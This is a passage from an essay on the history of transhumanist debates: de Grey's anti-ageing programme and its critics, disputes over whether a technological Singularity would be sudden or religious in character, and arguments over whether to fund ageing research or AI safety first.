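In this example, the woman would escape even if researchers took 100 years to halve the untreatable share of the damage. But the calculation combines all types of damage, and a single fatal type that nobody could treat would still kill her at the usual age. It also assumes a first treatment that gives her 25 years, and no such treatment existed.

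De Grey argued from the history of aviation that progress would be steady once the first treatment arrived. People failed to fly for centuries, but after the Wright brothers succeeded, Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic within 24 years, the first jet airliner followed 22 years later, and Concorde 20 years after that. He concluded that first breakthroughs are hard to predict but later improvements are not. By that reasoning, though, nobody can forecast well when the first treatment will arrive, and all the later progress depends on it. Aviation also stopped getting faster after Concorde. De Grey answered that people "couldn't be bothered" to go further, but would not lose interest in staying alive.

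Escape velocity also mattered to his moral case. He admitted that he would hesitate to spend a few billion dollars on a couple of extra decades for people in rich countries when the money could help people in poor countries who die much younger. But he thought the prospect of indefinite youth made the benefit large enough to justify the cost. The case for funding SENS therefore depends heavily on escape velocity, its more speculative half.

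### The Methuselarity

In his 2009 Summit talk, de Grey used "Methuselarity" to mean the moment when medicine reaches escape velocity. He credited someone else with the name in an interview quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Interview With Aubrey de Grey at h+ Magazine*. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting from the hall, noted his estimate that the first thousand-year-old and the first 150-year-old would be only about twenty years apart in age. He also told the audience that "Squishy stuff will be fine" after the Methuselarity, so nobody would need uploading.

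De Grey claimed that the Methuselarity would change human experience more than the Singularity would. Two years earlier he had called escape velocity "less dramatic" than the Singularity. The two statements are compatible because he thought the technical progress would be ordinary but its effect on people's lives enormous. He also expected people to use superintelligent computers mainly to remove dangers and annoyances. In *The Unmasking of True Human Nature*, de Grey (2009) predicted that people would eventually be satisfied with their condition and lose interest in better technology, so progress would slow. His ranking holds only if the machines stay under control, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would change human experience more than a cure for ageing would.

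De Grey took that danger seriously and was an adviser to the Singularity Institute. In *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007), he explained that he had once worked in AI research and could advise the institute on dealing with the media. He supported its plan to build Friendly AI before somebody else accidentally built an unfriendly one, though he did not know whether Friendly AI was possible.

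He was much less sure that a Singularity "would be a good thing", and he suggested that progress could be "too fast". He thought a manageable pace, set by the brains people already have, might be best. He also disliked talk of a posthuman future and preferred Julian Huxley's older idea of transhumanism, in which people go beyond their limits step by step and remain human.

He gave escape velocity a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 25 to 30 years if the research was well funded for the next ten years. If researchers were unlucky, it could take 100 years. He declined to predict a date for the Singularity, but he doubted Kurzweil's timetable because he thought technologies stall when the public loses enthusiasm for them.

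The transcript, posted in September 2007, assigns this talk to the 2006 Summit, probably wrongly. *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes no talk by de Grey before 2009, and *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006), posted a month before the event, does not list him as a speaker. In the talk he introduces himself by name and discusses why people should support the institute, so he may have recorded it as publicity.

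In the *h+* interview, de Grey said that life extension and accelerating change had little in common except the kind of person they attract. But he strongly supported AI research, because machines much smarter than people might solve the hardest problems of ageing sooner. He thought people could defeat ageing without such help, so he could work on it while doubting that a Singularity would be good. Whether his cause or the institute's should be funded first was a separate argument.

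### A prize for proving him wrong

In early 2005 the surgeon Sherwin Nuland profiled de Grey in MIT Technology Review's *Do You Want to Live Forever?* Nuland liked him and thought him brilliant, but objected to his plan on scientific and moral grounds. He argued that everything in the body affects everything else, so seven separate repairs would have effects nobody could predict. He also pointed out that researchers had not come close to solving any of the seven problems. Morally, he thought people should live out a natural span of up to about 120 years and then die. He believed that de Grey, with the best intentions, "would surely destroy us in attempting to preserve us".

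In *Aubrey de Grey Responds*, de Grey (2005) answered that engineers routinely manage systems whose parts affect one another, and that choosing where to intervene was the whole point of SENS. He mocked the moral objection by imagining Nuland in excellent health on the eve of his 120th birthday, with a cyanide pill by the bed. He attributed such views to a "pro-aging trance". He believed that people had good reason not to think about ageing while nothing could be done about it, and so had learned to defend it. This theory may describe some people, but it is hard to argue against because it treats disagreement as a symptom of the trance, and it doesn't answer the scientific objection.

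Specialists objected too. In November 2005, 28 of them signed *Science fact and the SENS agenda* (Warner, Anderson and colleagues, 2005), which de Grey called "highly negative" and full of errors. One signatory, the demographer S. Jay Olshansky, had told Nuland that he was "a big fan of Aubrey" and loved debating him.

By then *Technology Review* and the Methuselah Foundation had jointly offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". Five teams entered, and three met the terms. The biologist Preston Estep and eight co-authors wrote the strongest entry, *Life Extension Pseudoscience and the SENS Plan*, which listed twenty warning signs of pseudoscience in plans to extend life, such as untested cures, aggressive timetables, and accusing opponents of causing deaths.

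Estep and colleagues' most concrete argument concerned cancer. De Grey wanted to delete the genes that maintain telomeres, the tips of chromosomes, from a large share of the body's cells. Doctors would have to do this accurately in trillions of cells, and existing methods fell short by many orders of magnitude. The critics added that the result might be harmful even if the deletion succeeded. Mice bred without one of these genes died younger once their telomeres had worn down, and got more of certain cancers. As a safeguard, de Grey planned to give patients new stem cells about every ten years, before the old ones wore out, but nobody had tested that treatment either.

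They also accused him of leaving out damage that did not suit his plan, such as mutations that do not cause cancer and chemical changes that switch genes on or off. De Grey believed these built up too slowly to matter within several normal lifetimes. He replied that the build-up seemed to slow down in the only study they had cited with measurements at three or more ages. In *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, Estep answered that the study's graphs showed the build-up continuing at every age in normal mice and slowing only in mice with a genetic abnormality.

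The five judges included Craig Venter, who had helped to sequence the human genome, Nathan Myhrvold, formerly of Microsoft, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In July 2006 they announced that no entry had met the test (reposted in *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?*, Crabsallover, 2010). Myhrvold wrote for the panel that SENS was a collection of mostly untested hypotheses, which some people might find intriguing and others were free to doubt. He added that he would be surprised if most of de Grey's claims were right. Venter thought that Estep's team had not shown SENS to be unworthy of discussion, but that SENS's supporters had "not made a compelling case for it".

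The magazine still paid Estep's team its $10,000 half of the prize, which the team gave to a charity for research on ageing. Gobel called the payment "a perversion of the competition", because the challengers had lost. Estep complained that the panel contained no specialist in ageing, and that his team had never tried to prove SENS false, which is very hard to do with an untested plan. His complaint about the panel has some merit, but the wording of the challenge favoured de Grey, since an idea can be worth debating and still be very unlikely to work.

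The dispute was not simply between transhumanists and outsiders. In a 2005 letter that appears in Fight Aging!'s *A Fascinating Exchange (and Comments)*, Estep rejected SENS but accepted parts of the idea of escape velocity. He spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2008, a year before de Grey did.

### The forecast in late 2026

De Grey's forecast of 25 to 30 years runs until between 2032 and 2037, so it has not failed yet, but an earlier step is overdue. In 2004 he thought that, with about $100 million a year, researchers would very probably learn within ten years to treble the remaining lifespan of mice that were two-thirds of the way through life. They did not achieve this in ten years, but they did not receive that funding either. He can therefore say that nobody properly tested the mouse forecast, though that also makes it hard to learn anything from its failure.

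SENS has had more influence as a way of thinking than as a programme. De Grey and the research foundation that grew out of it parted ways in 2021. Many scientists now organise the subject around the "hallmarks of aging", a list of processes that overlaps with de Grey's own. García-Barranquero and Pérez-González found that the list's authors demand stronger evidence than de Grey does, and that they aim more for longer health than for radically longer life. One of his seven repairs, removing worn-out cells, has become a respectable field of research. The review *Cellular Senescence* describes it as one of the most promising routes to longer life, while noting that many people dismiss SENS as science fiction.

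Some of the most ambitious new work takes an approach that was not on his list. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a doctor injected a treatment called ER-100 into the eye of a man with glaucoma. Its developers hope to return old cells to a younger state instead of removing particular kinds of damage.

The idea of escape velocity has lasted longer than the dispute over SENS. Kurzweil said in 2024 that diligent people would reach it by 2029, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* (Steele, 2026) described a continuing debate over whether human lifespan has a fixed limit, and noted that AI might speed up medical progress. Alex Zhavoronkov, whose company Insilico uses AI to discover drugs, is more cautious. In the *Wall Street Journal*'s *Insilico's Co-CEO Has Big Hopes*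 (Negrin Ochoa, 2026), he called the idea that AI would soon double human lifespans "absolute nonsense". One of his company's drugs had lowered patients' biological age by as much as six years, as measured by proteins in their bodies, but he expected to need a decade to prove that it slows ageing. He said that no drug had yet been clinically proven to extend life.

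## Transhumanist critics of the Singularity and the charge of religion

De Grey doubted that a Singularity would be good for people. Max More, the Extropians' founder, doubted that it would be sudden, because he thought money, organisations and habits would slow the machines down. James Hughes and others on the left of the movement objected that talk of an inevitable Singularity drew attention away from politics. Several critics said the idea closely resembled the Christian Rapture, in which God suddenly takes believers up to heaven and leaves everybody else behind.

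### More's surge

In the debate that Hanson organised in 1998, More challenged two assumptions he found in Vinge's essay. One was that superintelligence would follow almost at once when AI reached the human level. More did not doubt that human-level AI would come, but he argued that humans already have human-level intelligence, and the scientists who study the mind have not used it to make anyone much cleverer. A faster mind of the same kind would still have a limited imagination and have to wait for experiments. He thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

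The other assumption was that a superintelligence would transform the world within weeks. More replied that it would need money and people's cooperation, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of the slower organisations around it. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved, because managers first had to reorganise the work. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

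The time companies need to adapt could greatly limit how much AI speeds up change. Suppose a new technology takes ten years to change an industry, with five years for invention and five for companies to adapt. If AI makes invention a hundred times faster, the whole change still takes just over five years. But this limit applies only while people carry out the slow step. An AI that ran its own companies and factories would not have to wait for managers, and More allowed that physical change could come faster if advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived before superintelligence.

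Yudkowsky answered More and other commentators in *Singularity Analysis*. He based his case on a particular design for a seed AI, which could rewrite its own program, and urged sceptics to study the design's details. The ability to rewrite itself weakens More's comparison with human researchers. But nobody had built the design, so nobody could check how quickly such an AI would improve.

According to More, an overnight transformation would seem more plausible to a computer scientist than to an economist. But in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Hanson expected a more dramatic break than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In a passage that Econlib (2008) quoted, he estimated that economic growth might speed up by 60 to 250 times. If the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would begin to double every year within three years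 of the first clear sign, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

Hanson pictured an economy in which billions of machines did the work themselves, while More pictured a few superintelligences working among people. More agreed that the number of superintelligences would matter a great deal.

More and Kurzweil (2002) publicly compared their forecasts in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*. More rejected the idea of a point beyond which nobody can foresee anything, and he did not expect a runaway AI to leave people behind. He thought people would become posthuman in stages, some sooner than others, and that medicine would probably defeat ageing before anyone built a superintelligence. His best guess for this transition was around the middle of the century, and he was fairly sure it would not come before 2020 or after 2100.

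Max More drew on his work advising businesses on how to cope with change. Companies often bought good software for dealing with customers but failed to benefit from it because they did not change their routines or their staff's incentives. Fuel cells had waited decades for wide use, and programming tools were improving only slowly. He thought the slower parts of progress would hold back the faster ones, perhaps by two years and perhaps by twenty. He had no way to model this delay, so he refused to name a date for the Singularity.

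Kurzweil answered that two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly affected his curves, and that people were adopting each new technology faster than the last. He compared legal and ethical obstacles to stones in a river, which the water flows around. He said software was also improving exponentially, with programmers' productivity doubling about every six years, compared with every year for the computing power that a dollar buys. These figures support More's argument at least as much as Kurzweil's. Over 24 years, programmers would become 16 times more productive and computing power per dollar would grow nearly 17 million times, so anything that needed both would advance at closer to the programmers' pace.

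Kurzweil also showed that changing one assumption in his equations turns a surge into a wall. He had assumed that the computing power a dollar buys, *V*, grows in proportion to knowledge, *W*. The roboticist Hans Moravec suggested to him that inventions multiply one another's effects. In that case *V* rises exponentially with *W*, and d*W*/d*t* = exp(*W*). The solution is *W* = −ln(*T* − *t*), which becomes infinite at a finite date, *T*. The two men agreed that Moravec's assumption was too optimistic and Kurzweil's too pessimistic. More did not dispute the mathematics, but he was wary of any argument that made progress inevitable.

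Near the end of their exchange, Kurzweil pointed out that his date for the Singularity, 2045, was only about five years from More's best guess. By then they disagreed mainly about certainty, since More thought fast progress was highly likely but not guaranteed. He argued that this difference mattered because people could die if progress were delayed. If religious conservatives held up stem-cell research for some years, a patient with a nerve disease might die even though the research later resumed.

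Thorstad (2022) continued this line of criticism in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the prediction of a rapid rise to far beyond human intelligence rests on implausible assumptions about growth. More also continued it in 2025 with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity", published in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. The faster but uneven progress at AI companies in 2026 fits a surge so far, but the early part of an intelligence explosion could look much the same.

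### One conjecture among many

The World Transhumanist Association did not require its members to take a side on the Singularity. Its *Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) lists "What is the singularity?" last among seven questions about technologies, after cryonics and uploading, and has a separate entry on superintelligence. The singularity answer begins "Some thinkers conjecture" and describes a hypothetical point at which progress becomes so fast that the world might change almost beyond recognition within months, days or even hours.

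Bostrom thought the most likely cause of the Singularity was a mind that rapidly improves itself, so this version is close to the intelligence explosion. He treated the claim that nobody can predict what comes afterwards as a separate claim that needs its own argument. He reported that transhumanists "differ widely" on how likely such a Singularity is, although almost all who expected one thought it would happen within the century.

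Another answer lists seven currents within transhumanism. Singularitarianism is fourth, after the Extropians, Hughes's democratic transhumanism and David Pearce's campaign to abolish suffering. The list also includes "salon transhumanism", for people who enjoy long conversations on the subject. According to Bostrom, Singularitarians expected the arrival of smarter-than-human minds to matter about as much as the appearance of *Homo sapiens*, and stressed that such minds must have an ethical sense.

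Bostrom was much firmer about danger. He named AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as sources of especially serious risks, and wrote that transhumanists recognise a moral duty to help reduce existential risk. A transhumanist could therefore think a sudden Singularity unlikely and still agree with the Singularity Institute that people should work on making AI safe.

### The missing politics

Hughes wanted transhumanism to become a mass movement that could win votes. In his 2002 paper on the movement's politics, he complained that libertarian transhumanists had little interest in solidarity between "posthumans" and "normals". He thought the Singularity suited them because it seemed bound to happen whatever people did, so nobody would have to campaign for safety rules, public research or treatments that everyone could afford.

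Hughes noticed that the Extropians did not always behave as if progress were inevitable. In 2001 Natasha Vita-More announced the Progress Action Coalition, a group to defend new technology against opponents ranging from Greenpeace to Bill Joy. He expected that campaigning against bills would force the Extropians to deal with party politics and to see how much science depends on the state.

In 2009 two of Hughes's colleagues at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank he had founded with Bostrom, made a similar case. Treder (2009) wrote in *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* that the institute's job was to promote principles that could steer technology, not to forecast which technologies would arrive. He argued that companies and governments shape inventions through decisions about money, rules and use, so people who care about the outcome should join the debates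 over those decisions now. He opened with a poll of the institute's readers that seemed to show that only 6 per cent thought a Singularity was certain before 2050. He published a correction after a reader pointed out that he had misread the software, which gave each statement's share of all the votes cast.

Treder also quoted the announcement of a talk that the futurist Jamais Cascio was due to give in New York on 3 October 2009, the day the Singularity Summit opened there. Cascio objected that leading supporters of the Singularity described the future in language "devoid of politics and culture". He thought this was mistaken and dangerous, because political power and social responsibility would do much to shape any intelligence explosion.

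This criticism fits Kurzweil best, and Yudkowsky had already made part of it. In June 2002, he told the SL4 list in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2002) that Kurzweil cared only about predicting the Singularity and reacted with "blank incomprehension" to the idea of influencing it. Ben Goertzel had said in Kurzweil's defense that Kurzweil was helping people to understand the Singularity and probably hoped to nudge it in a better direction.

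Yudkowsky wanted to influence the Singularity, not just forecast it, but he planned to do so through a small team of programmers and gave voters and regulators hardly any part. Hughes and his colleagues could fairly ask who had chosen the programmers. MIRI later wanted to halt work on superintelligence, which only governments could enforce. This brought the institute much closer to the view of Hughes and his colleagues that politics matters.

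The technoprogressives' approach also depended on prediction. Treder proposed to study several possible futures and persuade people in power to adopt policies that would improve the odds of a good one. A government choosing between spending on cheap medicine and spending on AI safety needs some idea of how likely each future is. If an intelligence explosion took only weeks, any useful law would also have to exist before it started.

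### "The Rapture for nerds"

The comparison with religion came largely from people who liked the idea of the Singularity or even expected one. In the 1998 debate, More wrote that the idea joined technological excitement to Christian hopes of an apocalypse. The Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg complained that people ended discussions by saying that nobody could predict anything after the Singularity, much as believers end them with "It is the Will of God". In the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division*, published the same year, a character calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". The phrase became a standard joke, usually as "the Rapture of the nerds", which Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used as the title of a 2012 novel.

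Max More took the danger seriously. In his exchange with Kurzweil, he described "Passive Singularitarians", who treat the Singularity as a form of salvation and leave the work to others. He already saw a "distressing number" of people who wanted much longer lives but apparently did not exercise or eat well, because they trusted medicine to cure ageing in time. He also feared that Vinge's talk of sudden change might encourage belief in a "Future Rapture".

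Kurzweil answered by suggesting that people may long for salvation so that they can anticipate the Singularity, and that religions had hijacked the idea rather than the other way round. More asked who could have given people this longing, since he saw no evidence that anyone had designed humans.

Hughes turned the comparison into a political criticism. In his paper, which was on the web by the start of 2002, he called the Singularity a "techno-Rapture" for secular, alienated and relatively powerless enthusiasts. Yudkowsky replied in a long message on 6 January, quoting the paper passage by passage. Hughes issued a revised version in March.

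| Subject | Hughes's first version | Yudkowsky's reply | Hughes in March 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Extropians mostly dismiss it, partly because they expect a Singularity | He had been the most worried person in a debate about runaway nanotechnology | Keeps the charge |
| Definition | An abrupt break in social life caused by genetics, cybernetics and nanotechnology | Whatever follows from greater-than-human intelligence of any kind | Drops "abrupt" and keeps the rest |
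| Religion | The idea has its roots in an old human longing for a perfect age | Technical arguments need a technical answer | Calls the belief rationally grounded, but says its popularity also comes from the appeal of apocalypse and redemption |
| Collective action | The Singularity needs none, like the Second Coming | The Singularity Institute exists in order to act | Keeps the charge |
| Who benefits | A technical elite rises and most likely everyone else dies | The institute wants the benefits to reach everybody | Keeps the charge |

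Hughes and Yudkowsky were each partly right about the definition. Yudkowsky said that Hughes's version was popular with outsiders but much rarer among transhumanists. Only a month earlier, however, More's lexicon had defined the Singularity with a similar mixture of nanotechnology, neuroscience and AI, so Hughes had described Extropian usage fairly. Hughes was wrong about Vinge, who had listed several routes to superhuman intelligence, not just self-willed machines. Yudkowsky corrected him, but Hughes repeated the mistake in March.

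Yudkowsky responded on collective action by asking, "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" Hughes was thinking of mass politics, which a small institute does not provide, but he had written as if Singularitarians simply waited. Yudkowsky also argued that Hughes had criticized the wrong group. He wrote that the Singularitarians were separate from the libertarian Extropians and included progressives such as Goertzel and the Australian writer Damien Broderick.

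As for who would benefit, Yudkowsky could point to his *Singularitarian Principles*, which excluded anyone who hoped to leave the rest of humanity behind. He could think of only two people who had argued for saving oneself, one of them den Otter, who had announced the TransVision meeting. He said other Singularitarians soon pushed such people to the margins. Hughes's best evidence was a remark by Moravec, whom he described as a member of the Extropians' board. When a critic asked about the social effects of intelligent robots, Moravec had said those effects were largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". This remark supports the charge against some believers in the Singularity, but not against Yudkowsky's group.

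Yudkowsky's argument about religion was the strongest part of his reply. He checked the 1997 paper by John Bozeman that Hughes had cited, and found that it mentioned the Singularity only in passing and gave no evidence linking it to religion. He also pointed out that people had wanted to fly, and had told stories about winged angels, long before the Wright brothers, and that this did not stop the aeroplane from working. Anyone who thinks the Singularity is impossible therefore has to answer the technical arguments for it.

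This is correct, but people who wanted to fly also jumped off towers wearing home-made wings. A strong wish for something does not show that it is impossible, but it is a reason to check the arguments of the people who want it. Hughes comes much closer to this view in the March version of his paper, where he concedes that the belief has rational grounds and uses religion only to help explain its popularity.

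### Messiahs and Terminators

Ten years later Hughes returned to the subject and sorted believers in the Singularity by the outcome they expected. Kurzweil was the most optimistic, expecting machines to bring long life and solve social problems for almost everyone. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis expected runaway machines like those in the *Terminator* films. Moravec thought robots would inherit the future along with some uploaded humans. Hughes compared this to Christian stories about people left behind by the Rapture. John Smart expected people and computers to merge into a "global brain". He often compared this with the ideas of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and paleontologist who thought humanity would finally unite with God.

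Hughes first called the Singularity Institute "messianic" in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 collection that also contains Yudkowsky's two chapters. He described the institute's work as a "semi-monastic" attempt to build a god out of a machine to protect humanity from the Terminator, and considered it magical thinking.

The plan was messianic in one way, since a single being was supposed to save everyone. But messianic believers usually trust that the saviour will come, whereas Yudkowsky thought no Friendly AI would appear unless somebody worked out how to build one. Whether the plan was magical thinking also depends on whether people can solve that technical problem. Nobody had solved it by 2012, which was a good reason to doubt the plan, but comparing the plan with religion does not strengthen that reason.

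Hughes's scheme is also very flexible. He classifies a hopeful forecast as millennial, a frightening one as apocalyptic, and a hope of escaping the frightening one as messianic. Almost any large prediction about the human future would fit one of these categories, so a good fit is weak evidence that religious feeling produced the belief.

### What scholars of religion found

In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci found that the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil share a pattern with ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. These writers find the present world and the human body inadequate, and they expect a perfect new world in which people will have perfect new bodies. Geraci also argued that such promises help researchers in robotics and AI win prestige and money. His argument can explain why a scientist might prefer to describe the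 future dramatically, even if every technical claim is sound.

In 2012 the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compared Kurzweil's Singularity with the Rapture as popular American Christian writers describe it. Believers in each expect a sudden change to transform human bodies within a fairly short time. But Christians expect God to bring about the Rapture, whereas Kurzweil expects the Singularity to come from engineers, whose progress can be checked along the way.

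Horváth and Lovász (2026), in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, went further and argued that transhumanism can count as a religion. They took their test from the psychologist William James, who looked for religion in personal experience more than in churches or doctrines. James identified four marks of mystical experiences: they cannot be put into words, they seem to give deep knowledge, they are brief, and they seem to come from a greater power while the person is passive.

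This test may suit someone who feels awe at the thought of uploading, but is less useful for judging a belief about AI. Good's argument about machines that design better machines is easy to put into words, and anyone can examine it without a special experience. The test is also very broad. Horváth and Lovász suggest that even video conferencing might be an early transhumanist ritual, because it lets people leave their bodies behind. They also describe Kurzweil's Singularity as a godlike AI beyond human control, although he used the word for a period of very rapid change in which people merge with their machines.

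Bostrom had given a more modest answer in the FAQ, writing that transhumanism is not a religion but might serve some of the same purposes, such as giving people a sense of direction. He added that transhumanists rely on science and engineering to reach their goals, not on supernatural help.

The Mormon Transhumanist Association, which Hughes counted among the largest transhumanist groups, welcomed the comparison with religion that embarrassed other transhumanists. Mormons already believed that human beings can become gods. In a 2006 document, the association compared the Mormon teaching of the Millennium, a coming age of peace, with the Singularity, and the resurrection of the body with radical life extension. It also borrowed Kurzweil's point that people wrongly expect change to continue at a constant pace.

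The Mormon document suggests that people may have a religious duty to transfigure and resurrect one another, and it compares this with scientists' work on longer life. It also calls on readers to study and reduce the risks of the Singularity. Hughes had linked religious expectation with passivity, but these Mormons used their faith as a reason to act.

### Has hope outrun the evidence?

A forecast can resemble religious belief and still be true. The resemblance could help explain why people are overconfident in the forecast, but first someone has to show that they are.

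One test is whether people's forecasts match their personal hopes. If fear of death drives the belief, older people should predict earlier dates, so that they live to see the Singularity. The study of AI forecasts that the Singularity Institute described in 2012 found no such pattern, since dates about two decades away were popular at every age. This suggests that forecasters tend to choose dates near enough to be exciting but too far off to be proved wrong soon, which researchers with no interest in immortality could also do.

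Some transhumanists' forecasts were too early. In a poll in early 2002, members of the Extropians' list expected the next breakthrough that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" in 2017 on average, and Yudkowsky once hoped to have a superintelligence by about 2010. But Good, who was not a transhumanist, also made a forecast in 1965 that was too early. A critic who blames religious feeling for such errors would have to show that transhumanists' forecasts were worse than those of other people who knew as much about computers.

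A third test is whether people change their minds. Yudkowsky gave up his early belief that a superintelligence would naturally be good, though it was the most comforting part of his view. Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029. His persistence could be a sign of faith, but it is not good evidence of an error, because recent forecasts make the date look reasonable.

More judged belief in the Singularity by how believers behaved. Someone who stops looking after their health or spends their savings because they expect the Singularity soon is taking a large risk on an uncertain date. More gave only his impression of the people he met, and nobody seems to have counted how many transhumanists lived this way or compared them with their neighbours.

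### "Superlative" futures

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric in California and was a friend of Hughes, rejected nearly all of these forecasts. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) used "superlative" to describe a kind of futurism that exaggerates ordinary advertising about technology until it becomes a faith. Its followers expect superintelligence, superhuman abilities and unlimited wealth, and think they are being scientific.

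Carrico argued that "technology" in general does not exist, only many separate technologies. At any moment some of them are speeding up while others stall or disappear, so he thought it made no sense to say that technology as a whole is accelerating. He also denied that progress exists apart from somebody's aims. A treatment or machine is an improvement for particular people and purposes, and it has drawbacks that may fall on others. He thought futurists hide these choices when they call a development inevitable. He gave the example of nuclear power, which its supporters once expected to become "too cheap to meter".

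The first argument works well against Kurzweil's claim that a single law covers all technology, but it is weaker against the intelligence explosion, which concerns one technology and does not require the others to speed up first. The argument about costs and aims would still matter even if every forecast came true, because someone would have to decide who controls the machines.

A commenter who called himself "Utilitarian" had already answered many of these points on Carrico's blog. He agreed that "immortality" was a misleading word and that transhumanists paid too little attention to mainstream scientists who doubted their predicted dates. But he saw nothing religious in the idea that a self-improving AI might enter a period of rapid feedback. He wrote that people turn to both homeopathy and antibiotics because they want to get well, so a critic has to ask which one works.

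Another commenter replied that impartial examination was impossible inside the movement because it was a cult. He recalled from memory that an SL4 member had once blamed himself for nearly destroying the world by trying to write an AI over Christmas, and that nobody on the list had seemed to find this outrageous. "Utilitarian" agreed that the chance of an amateur doing so was close to zero, but rejected the claim that the movement had one infallible guru, since its best-known thinkers often criticised one another.

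"Utilitarian" said he would pay for a professional survey of AI researchers' expectations, like the existing surveys of climate scientists. This was sensible because it would have given the transhumanists' forecasts an outside standard. Researchers have since carried out several such surveys. Carrico said he would not discuss whether superintelligence was feasible, or when it might arrive, until its supporters understood what "intelligence" meant. But in the same reply he said the chances of advanced AI arising deliberately or by accident were both "sufficiently close to zero" that comparing them was a waste of time. That estimate is very hard to defend in 2026, when AI companies have deliberately built systems that carry out part of their own research.

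## Whether to end ageing first or make AI safe first

In November 2009, readers of LessWrong sent in questions for Yudkowsky to answer on video. One reader had $1,000 to give away and asked why he should give it to the Singularity Institute instead of the SENS Foundation, a charity that funded research on de Grey's repair programme. He had so far given about six times as much to SENS as to the Singularity Institute.

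The donor thought Friendly AI would bring the greater benefit. But he expected SENS to succeed sooner, which would stop deaths from ageing and help keep him alive until somebody built a friendly AI. He could also see that more money would let SENS hire more scientists, buy better equipment and test more compounds. He was less sure what an extra dollar would do at the Singularity Institute, though he admitted knowing less about it.

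Yudkowsky did not want to compete with the SENS Foundation for the money. He replied that he usually avoided this kind of pitch because he thought of the foundation as fellow travellers and good publicity for either group helped both. According to *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he filmed his answers on 11 December and skipped some of the questions. The donor seems to have organised the event himself, but his question is not among the 30 in *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*.

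The closest thing to an answer came from Yudkowsky, when someone else asked whether intelligent people should do anything except work on the Singularity or earn money for groups such as the Singularity Institute and the Methuselah Foundation. He largely accepted the idea, saying it was "crunch time for the entire human species", and recommended giving to the Singularity Institute. He did not mention research on ageing. The questioner recalled that Peter Thiel, who gave money to both causes, had told a panel at the latest Singularity Summit that he wished string theorists would switch to AI or ageing, and that nobody there had disagreed.

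Anna Salamon, who worked for the Singularity Institute, told the donor that the institute would use his money to get more talented or powerful people working on the risks of AI, and that $1,000 would buy nearly a month of a junior researcher's time. She guessed, very crudely, that each dollar would save, on average, eight people then alive and vastly more in the future.

About 6.8 billion people were alive in 2009, so at eight lives saved per dollar, $1 million would cut the risk of human extinction by about 0.12 percentage points. That rate could hold only for the first donations. If it continued, $850 million would save everyone on Earth, which is possible only if everyone was certain to die in a catastrophe without the money.

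De Grey made a similar estimate for his own cause in a 2018 interview. He thought a billion dollars would bring the defeat of ageing forward by about ten years and save perhaps 400 million lives, or one life for every $2.50. By these two estimates, a dollar did 20 times as much good at the Singularity Institute. But both came from people raising money for their own organisations, and either could easily be wrong by more than a factor of 20.

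### Yudkowsky's brother

People who wanted to make AI safe first cared as much about death as those who wanted to end ageing first. In November 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) told three transhumanist email lists that his brother Yehuda had died at 19. He described his anger that such deaths could happen, and at the religious consolations he had heard at the funeral. He put the world's deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 1.8 a second, and estimated that 20,000 people had died while he was writing. Cryonics organisations had together preserved about as many people as die in one minute.

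Yudkowsky gave $1,800 to his own institute in Yehuda's memory and suggested that anyone who objected to it give to de Grey's Methuselah Foundation instead. He clearly preferred his own institute, but he presented both charities as fighting the same enemy.

Many readers saw them that way too. One replied that some members of the Extropians' list worked on AI and others on defeating ageing biologically, but that they disagreed only about means. Yudkowsky's friend Michael Wilson had told him, "We shall have to work faster." Yudkowsky welcomed this, but another reader answered that they would have to work smarter.

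### The case for each order

Those who wanted to put AI first argued that a friendly superintelligence would also cure ageing, which was the goal of SENS, whereas an unfriendly one would kill everyone, including anyone SENS had rejuvenated.

People who put ageing first replied that biologists already knew a good deal about ageing, whereas nobody knew how to build a friendly AI. They also argued that each day's delay would mean about 100,000 more deaths, and that people have to stay alive to benefit from anything that comes later, including a superintelligence.

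In 2007 Michael Anissimov, who later worked for the Singularity Institute, complained on his blog, *Accelerating Future*, about life extensionists who were obsessed with sparse diets and SENS but apparently unaware that humanity might go extinct. Fight Aging!'s *The Lifeboat Viewpoint* quoted him at length. Developing SENS would be "worse than useless", he wrote, if people destroyed themselves a few years later. He wanted life extensionists to deal with existential risk first and ageing afterwards, and thought those whose bodies could not last that long should sign up for cryonics.

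"Worse than useless" is too strong, because a few extra years of health are worth having even if a disaster follows. His complaint makes more sense if it is about money and attention, but then its force depends on whether life extensionists would otherwise have spent theirs on preventing extinction. Cryonics is also at least as uncertain as SENS.

Fight Aging! answered that people have usually noticed such threats and organised against them as they emerged. It considered overreaction the more likely mistake, while research on radical life extension remained short of money. This argument works for dangers that grow slowly or give a warning, but an intelligence explosion might do neither. However, many more people have since begun working on the dangers of AI, well before anyone has built a superintelligence, which partly supports the blog's view of how people behave.

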